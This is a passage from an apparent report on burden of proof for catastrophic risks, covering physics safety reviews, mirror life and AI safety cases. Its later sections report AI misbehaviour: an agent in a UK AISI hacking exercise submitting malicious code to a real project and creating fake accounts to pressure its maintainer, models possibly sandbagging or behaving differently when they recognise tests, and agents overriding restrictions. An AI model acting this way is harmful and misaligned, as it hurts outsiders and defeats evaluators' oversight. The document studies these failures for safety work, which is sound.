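The incidents strengthen the triggering case because they show that capable agents sometimes override restrictions they understand, and that a leading developer can take months to notice. This is enough to require OpenAI and companies with similar agents to explain why the next generation will not do the same with greater skill. A convincing explanation would cover how often the behaviour occurs, whether it also becomes less frequent in situations the new training did not cover, and how the company would know if an agent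 had merely learned to hide it. The incidents are much weaker support for a permanent ban on superhuman AI, because they do not show whether developers can correct the problem.

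## How did physicists and biologists argue about catastrophes they could not test?

A developer who has to answer a credible warning needs examples of good answers. Physicists have given several, because they have more than once had to decide whether to run an experiment that somebody thought might destroy the world. Biologists now face a similar decision about whether to create a new kind of organism, and many have concluded that nobody should.

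### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the first atomic bomb, suggested that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction around the world. The project was secret, so only Teller's colleagues could answer him.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the calculation in the report LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons radiate energy, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to the radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the most extreme temperatures.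 Reaching those would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was planning, and a further kind of energy loss would then have stopped the reaction.

They finished the report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so the people who authorised the test must have relied on earlier versions of the argument. Even in 1946, the three thought more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

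Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million risk meant some 7,000 expected deaths. Yet according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton also thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk at all.

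Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found nothing in LA-602 from which the figure of three in a million could have been calculated. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. The physicists had a good argument that the atmosphere would not burn, but they had not calculated the probability that it would.

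The same laboratory later got a different calculation badly wrong. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test of March 1954 to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test to show that experts can understand a theory and still apply it wrongly when lives are at stake. But the Bravo designers had to predict the yield, so an error in either direction would have made them wrong. Teller and his co-authors only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and they had exaggerated the gains, so their conclusion could still be right despite some mistakes.

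### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Walter Wagner, a member of the public, wrote to *Scientific American* asking whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it could not, but mentioned strangelets as a slightly more conceivable danger, and newspapers took up the story.

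Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained strange quarks. Some theorists have speculated that such matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei. If so, a negatively charged strangelet would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. A positively charged one would repel nuclei and do no harm.

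The laboratory asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that a disaster would require four things: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to matter, they carry a negative charge, and a heavy-ion collision can make one. Theory counted against all four. The review also dismissed black holes, because gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times too weak to create them.

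They then pointed to cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some are heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to block them. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei have hit iron on the lunar surface at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be strange matter by now.

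The weak point in this argument is speed. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might break up before it can grow. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in deep space. Those collisions would sometimes produce slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and convert them. Each conversion would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare.

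Other physicists found a gap in that argument too. A strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay long before it reached a star, but might still start a disaster on Earth. Dar and colleagues had conceded that somebody can always invent a special assumption to defeat an argument. Jaffe and colleagues replied that a loophole in the astronomical evidence does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Their reply is strong as long as the theory is right, since they said the case for safety rested mainly on theory.

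### How small is small enough?

Kent thought the physicists had never seriously asked what level of risk would be acceptable. An early version of the Brookhaven review had described an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers withdrew the phrase and said that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. They also tightened their figures. Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion:

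| Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's ten years | Limit | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Kent's proposed ceiling | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00006 |

Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a limit on the risk that allowed for 120 expected deaths was not reassuring by itself. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths. Dar and colleagues had written that their result made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But a risk of up to 1 in 500 million a year could add up to a high probability of destroying the Earth over that time.

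These are upper limits rather than estimates of the risk, and Kent acknowledged that the true risk could be zero. The objection matters most if the astronomical evidence has to establish safety on its own, as several physicists had initially suggested it could.

Kent derived his ceiling of 10⁻¹⁵ a year from British rules on radioactive waste, which require operators to keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million a year. Such a risk typically threatens about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than that, so Kent made the acceptable probability a billion times smaller.

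That is hard to defend if only people now alive count. By the threshold formula from earlier, a ceiling of 10⁻¹⁵ is right only if holding RHIC back for a year would cost the equivalent of 0.000006 lives. At $10 million a life, this is $60. Kent accepted that weighing the benefits might show the ceiling to be too strict. It looks more reasonable if future generations count too. On Kent's rough estimate, destroying the Earth would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, and a ceiling of 10⁻¹⁵ then corresponds to a benefit of about $1 billion a year, which is at least a conceivable value for a large physics laboratory. (Kent himself suggested tightening the ceiling to 10⁻²² in that case.)

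Kent's complaint about procedure is easier to accept. He understood that the American government had approved RHIC partly because of the original review, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again after the reviewers changed it. The physicists had taken on the burden of proof, but they had also chosen the standard of proof after they knew what their evidence could show.

### Survival is biased evidence

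Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different problem, which is that people can only ever observe that their own planet has survived. Even if cosmic disasters destroyed most planets within 10,000 years, everyone still alive would live on a lucky planet.

This bias only slightly weakens the evidence from the Moon, since people could have watched the Moon collapse and lived to report it. It matters most for a third feared disaster, vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent collision might tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could observe it before it arrived. Jaffe and colleagues had relied on the fact that about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had not set it off.

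Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to avoid the bias. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. Nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

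A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, called their method fundamentally wrong for most of the disasters they discussed. The method assumes that a disaster would also stop planets from forming later in the same region. Vacuum decay would do this, but hostile robots from another star, one of Tegmark and Bostrom's examples, would be more likely to invade planets that already exist. In that case, the date of the Earth's formation can't be used to estimate how often they invade.

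Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had already been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction. The missing step turned out not to matter, but nobody knew that when the machine started.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The next large machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN. By then, some theorists thought that space might have extra dimensions too small to notice, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If so, the LHC might create microscopic black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that this idea undermined Wilczek's earlier reason for ruling them out.

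Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. Nobody had observed the process, though, and a few theorists questioned whether it always happens. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) thought these doubts contradicted basic quantum mechanics, but they still asked what would happen if Hawking were wrong.

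Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays must already have made charged ones in the atmosphere, and the Earth would have slowed and trapped them. Since the Earth has survived, charged black holes are harmless. A neutral one made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth, but one made at the LHC might move slowly enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes.

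Giddings and Mangano's answer depends on a distance called the crossover radius, below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If the radius is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If the radius is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the radius is. They also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in stars.

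CERN's management commissioned a broader review at the same time. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ across the visible universe. They also concluded that there was no danger.

Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and Mangano was also a co-author of the black-hole study. Kent had already asked for experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk, another try to show that it is real, and each repeatedly criticise the other's work. Both proposals would have been inexpensive compared with a machine that cost more than $5 billion.

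A safety analysis for one collider does not automatically cover the next. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the LHC analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a number assumes that the argument behind it contains no mistake, and nobody can be that sure of any long argument. Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

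P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Suppose this is one in a billion, and that the reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The overall risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

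An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance that the reasoning is flawed may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

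The remaining number, P(*X*|not *A*), is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(*X*|not *A*), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

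Such an argument seems available, though. A mistake in a safety paper doesn't make the LHC dangerous. A disaster would still require space to have suitable extra dimensions, and the black holes would have to fail to evaporate, still lose their charge, and grow quickly inside the Earth. If each of these four conditions had a one in ten chance given the ones before it, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, well below 0.15%. A discovery big enough to overturn Hawking's prediction might change the other odds as well. That is a reason to check how the conditions are related, but it doesn't justify assuming a figure above 0.15%.

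Combining arguments helps because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for doing this, since the evidence from stars is needed only if the theory of evaporation is wrong. If two arguments are fully independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. Real arguments usually share some assumptions, so the gain is smaller.

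### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the LHC until the American government had assessed the collider's effect on the environment. The government had paid $531 million towards the machine, less than a tenth of the cost. The court dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), for lack of jurisdiction. The judge also rejected an argument based on the European version of the precautionary principle, which has no force in American law.

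In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the result. It held that a plaintiff must show a credible threat of harm, and Wagner had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm". The American government also did not control CERN, so an order against the government would not have stopped the collider.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave a fuller answer to a German woman living in Zurich (BVerfG, 2010). The judges held that the state of science must practically rule out a research project causing a catastrophe of apocalyptic scale. The government must also look for relevant evidence and have experts assess it, but it does not have to disprove every warning by experiment. The complainant must first explain coherently why a danger exists, because otherwise officials could not tell serious warnings from arbitrary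 prophecies. This requirement is close to a triggering case. The judges found that she had not met it, since even the scientists on her side said only that nobody had refuted their models. The judges had asked her for much less than proof, although one headline, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), implied that she had carried the whole burden.

A German court later ruled against the collider's opponents too. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a state justice ministry statement that relied on CERN's own safety reports.

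In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) suggests that judges can do more than defer to physicists. They can examine how likely the theory is to be defective, how carefully the scientists worked, and whether bias or neglect could have affected them. A judge can notice that most of the reviewers worked for the laboratory under review without understanding the physics of extra dimensions. Suspicious circumstances could justify ordering an independent review, even though they would not show that the machine was dangerous.

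### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse. Some biologists had hoped to make one, out of curiosity and because the body has trouble breaking down mirror molecules, which makes them promising as drugs.

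In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues to stop working towards mirror cells, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary cells. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had previously worked towards making them, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares proteins for immune cells, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so mirror versions of them might spread through soil, water and living hosts.

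Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not give a probability. They also doubt that containment would work. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, or someone could deliberately remove the dependence.

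The group proposes that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one, although the group does not say what evidence would be compelling. The proposal would still allow research on individual mirror molecules and non-mirror synthetic cells, but not the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

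The proposal avoids some of the problems of a broader ban. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and that chemists could make most of the useful molecules by other means, so little would be lost if the warning proved wrong.

Support has grown since. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the research institute founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, recommends the same default. Scientists discussed the risks at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium that year. But these recommendations are not binding, and a laboratory that disagreed could still try to gather the components.

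### What physicists had that AI developers lack

The physicists could meet their burden of proof mainly because they had well-tested theories and because similar events had already happened in nature without causing a catastrophe. Teller and his co-authors knew how hot electrons lose energy, even though they had to guess how readily nitrogen fuses. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating what goals a training method will give a system.

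AI also lacks natural precedents like cosmic rays, which reassured physicists because many were more energetic than anything the LHC could produce. Existing AI models are the nearest equivalent, but they are less capable than the systems people worry about, so a developer is like a physicist who has only observed weaker collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom also warn that their limits do not apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology. Unlike particles, AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

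Advanced AI, like mirror life, has no natural precedent. But the recommendation against creating mirror life is easy to accept partly because the organisms would have few unique uses and nobody depends on them. AI has many unique uses and people already depend on it, so a default of not building it would mean giving up far more.

AI developers can still borrow the physicists' methods. They can replace uncertain assumptions with pessimistic ones, for instance by supposing that a model has hostile goals and asking whether it could act on them. They can also build safety cases from several independent arguments.

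The formula for mistaken arguments also applies to AI, though differently. Price observes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would hardly change the estimate to allow for a small chance of error. The correction matters much more for a developer that claims a tiny risk. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but its argument has a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000. Recalculating the company's figure as one in a billion would barely change that, while a second, independent argument could reduce it substantially.

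## Can an AI developer show that its system is safe?

Engineers in other dangerous industries already combine several arguments into one claim about safety, using a method called a safety case. In it, a company argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, and gives evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Industries from petrochemicals to self-driving cars have since adopted it.

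Older safety rules mostly specified how companies should build things, such as how thick to make a pipe. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe. Under the newer approach, the company has to answer that question and bears the burden of proof. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that reviewers assume a system is unsafe until the company's argument convinces them otherwise.

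### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. The main claim is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, such as the claim that the model lacks each of several dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results, experts' views on which abilities are dangerous, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model do harm. The case also states the setting in which it holds, including who has access and what monitoring is in place. It allows for improvements to prompts and supporting software over a year, after which the developer must write a new case.

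People easily mistake evidence for an argument. A score of 20% on a hacking test is evidence, but a reader still needs a reason to think that a model with that score could not carry out a serious attack. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI because it gives evidence, but no such reason, for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce. Most practitioners consider them effective, but their judgment may be biased because they write safety cases for a living.

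### Proposals for AI

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out an influential version for AI. They describe four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
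- Deference: AI advisers who are at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability and move down the list as their systems become more capable. The arguments get harder to make. For example, an AI adviser's opinion is weak evidence unless somebody has shown that the adviser is trustworthy. The paper rates sixteen example arguments, and none gets full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI.

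*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that regulators name the risks and set a limit for each, and that developers be required to show that they are below the limits. Its illustrative limits include a 1 in 100,000 chance of AI escaping human control and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an economic shock that society has not prepared for. The paper does not specify what period the limits cover, which matters because small risks from successive models add up.

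A developer's evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or its training. Wasil and colleagues suggest a test for tools meant to read a model's internal workings. Researchers would try the tools on models that produce identical outputs, some of which had learned to follow instructions only when somebody seemed to be watching. If the tools could not tell the models apart, a developer could hardly cite the tools' results as evidence that its own model was honest. As of 2024, research on internal workings had not produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

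Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases from their existing safety policies. They expected that cases for much more capable systems would need significant research breakthroughs.

All these proposals depend on somebody choosing sensible limits. Under the earlier threshold formula, a limit of 1 in 10 million a year is right for an event that kills 1,000 people only if withholding the model for a year does as much harm as losing 0.0001 lives. At $10 million a life, that is $1,000, far too little for a widely used chatbot. If the event would kill everyone, the same limit implies harm equal to losing about 800 lives, as Price's aviation figure did. A single limit for every event that kills at least 1,000 people therefore makes little sense, and Clymer and colleagues are right to recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes.

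### An inability argument, step by step

Suppose a developer claims that its model could not break into a large company's network and take it over, even with all safeguards off. Clymer and colleagues describe a standard argument for this kind of claim, which requires six other claims to be true. The argument relies on a "red team" of specialists who look for ways the model could cause harm, and on safe tasks that stand in for those harmful actions.

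| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified the ways the model could do it | The team overlooks one |
| A model that fails the stand-in tasks could not do the real thing | Some real networks are easier to attack than the simulated one |
| The model fails the tasks even after training on them | It would succeed occasionally, but the team made too few attempts |
| That training brings out everything the model can do | The model needed more computing time, or did badly on purpose |
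| The model will still be unable to do it throughout its period of use | The developer updates it, or users connect it to better software |
| The red team is about as good at finding methods as real users and the model itself | Thousands of users try things that a small team did not |

If each of the six claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 74%.

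Recent tests of hacking ability show how the claims about training and time can fail. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. UK AISI found that models got further in the attack when they were allowed to process more text, up to the largest amount it tried. A developer that stopped its tests early would have underestimated the models' hacking ability.

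In May 2026, the institute tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a month after the model's launch. The new version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had solved "Cooling Tower" before, so a developer could have based an inability argument on it at the launch, but that argument would have lasted only about a month. Once a model completes a simulation, its developer can no longer cite that simulation as evidence that the model can't break into a well-defended real network, although the success doesn't prove that it can.

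Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Under this argument, a misaligned AI working inside the company could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. The company's tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing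 faulty software.

The Knight Capital example does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion. The CrowdStrike example does, but DeepMind had written elsewhere that severe harm meant significant harm to humanity, and a temporary computer outage may not qualify. DeepMind did not define the term in its safety case, so readers cannot tell whether the CrowdStrike example refutes the case. The reviewers' complaint about timing is harder to answer. DeepMind's argument relies on the model lacking the ability to understand its own situation. That ability makes a model more dangerous but also more useful, so the company is working to improve it.

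Anthropic's researchers hoped to argue separately that Claude Opus 4 could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that people would stop it if it tried. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the first argument as "getting pretty dubious", because unmonitored models could already do a good deal of harm. The team instead listed nine routes to catastrophe and combined different kinds of evidence against each.

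### What testing can prove

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm has to show that the model will behave well, or that safeguards will stop it if it doesn't. The obvious way is to test the model many times and see whether anything goes wrong.

Suppose the model fails with probability *f* on each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

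(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A stricter standard of proof requires more trials. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million takes about 69 million trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, it takes about 30 million trials if none fail and about 47 million if one does.

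A maker of aircraft engines could not feasibly run this many trials, but an AI developer can run many copies of a model at once. If each trial takes an hour, 100,000 copies could complete 30 million trials in less than two weeks.

However, the result would be a failure rate per trial, and people use AI a great deal. A model that fails once in 10 million conversations will fail about 100 times a day if it holds a billion conversations a day. The limit Buhl and colleagues suggested was a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe per year of worldwide use. To test that directly, a developer would need 30 million years of worldwide use without a catastrophe.

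Developers therefore need an argument that connects frequent, testable failures to rare, untestable ones. Suppose a catastrophe could happen only if four safeguards all failed, and each safeguard passed 300 trials. Each failure rate is then below about 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is below about 1 in 100 million, so 1,200 trials support a bound that would otherwise take about 300 million. But nearly all of that reassurance depends on the failures being independent, and an AI clever enough to defeat one safeguard might well defeat the others for the same reason.

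The trials must also be representative. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put more effort than testers into making a model misbehave, and that some rare inputs may cause failures that no tester sees. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves perfectly whenever it does, only the other trials provide evidence about how it behaves in use. When it recognises a share *r* of the trials, the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). A developer therefore needs ten times as many trials to reach the same bound if the model recognises 90% of them, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

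### The UK institute's study of its own incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that the attack caused no real-world harm.

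That October, the institute released a study of why this had happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

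A model's answers can differ from its actions, which is a serious problem for a safety case. A developer might ask a model thousands of questions about right and wrong and get good answers every time, but those answers would be weak evidence of how it would behave halfway through a long and difficult task.

The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not go through with an attack, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

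| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
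| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the scores mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult. Its score is therefore evidence of inability, which its successors may not share, and OpenAI's two later models did attack.

Opus 5.5's score looks more like evidence of trustworthiness, but the sample size limits what it can show. A rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 implies roughly 300 runs or more, and if Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A bigger problem is that Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests. Anthropic and the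 institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, so researchers cannot settle the matter by counting only the runs in which it does not mention a test. When the institute asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of alignment, although the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

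Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better if it thought that real people could get hurt. A developer therefore cannot correct for awareness just by adding a safety margin, because it does not know whether the test overstates or understates the risk.

The problem also appeared in separate work on whether models would sabotage safety research, where UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. Monitoring real use would give a developer representative trials, but only after the release that the safety case was supposed to justify.

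### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger of such a fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as form-filling. Safety engineers now use the Nimrod as a standard warning about "paper safety".

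Clymer and colleagues conclude from such failures that a safety case can leave out an important danger, and that reviewers may not notice because they are busy checking what it does contain. They recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, so that regulators can compare the two. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's defence ministry considered the idea and rejected it. Outside critics can still be useful. Barrett and colleagues found serious gaps in DeepMind's argument with about four person-months of work, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

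In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a related worry that people who write a safety case will get into the habit of arguing that a model is safe. Greenblatt would rather they collected evidence about the risk, whatever it showed. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect such evidence, from the start of development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies only to bad ones.

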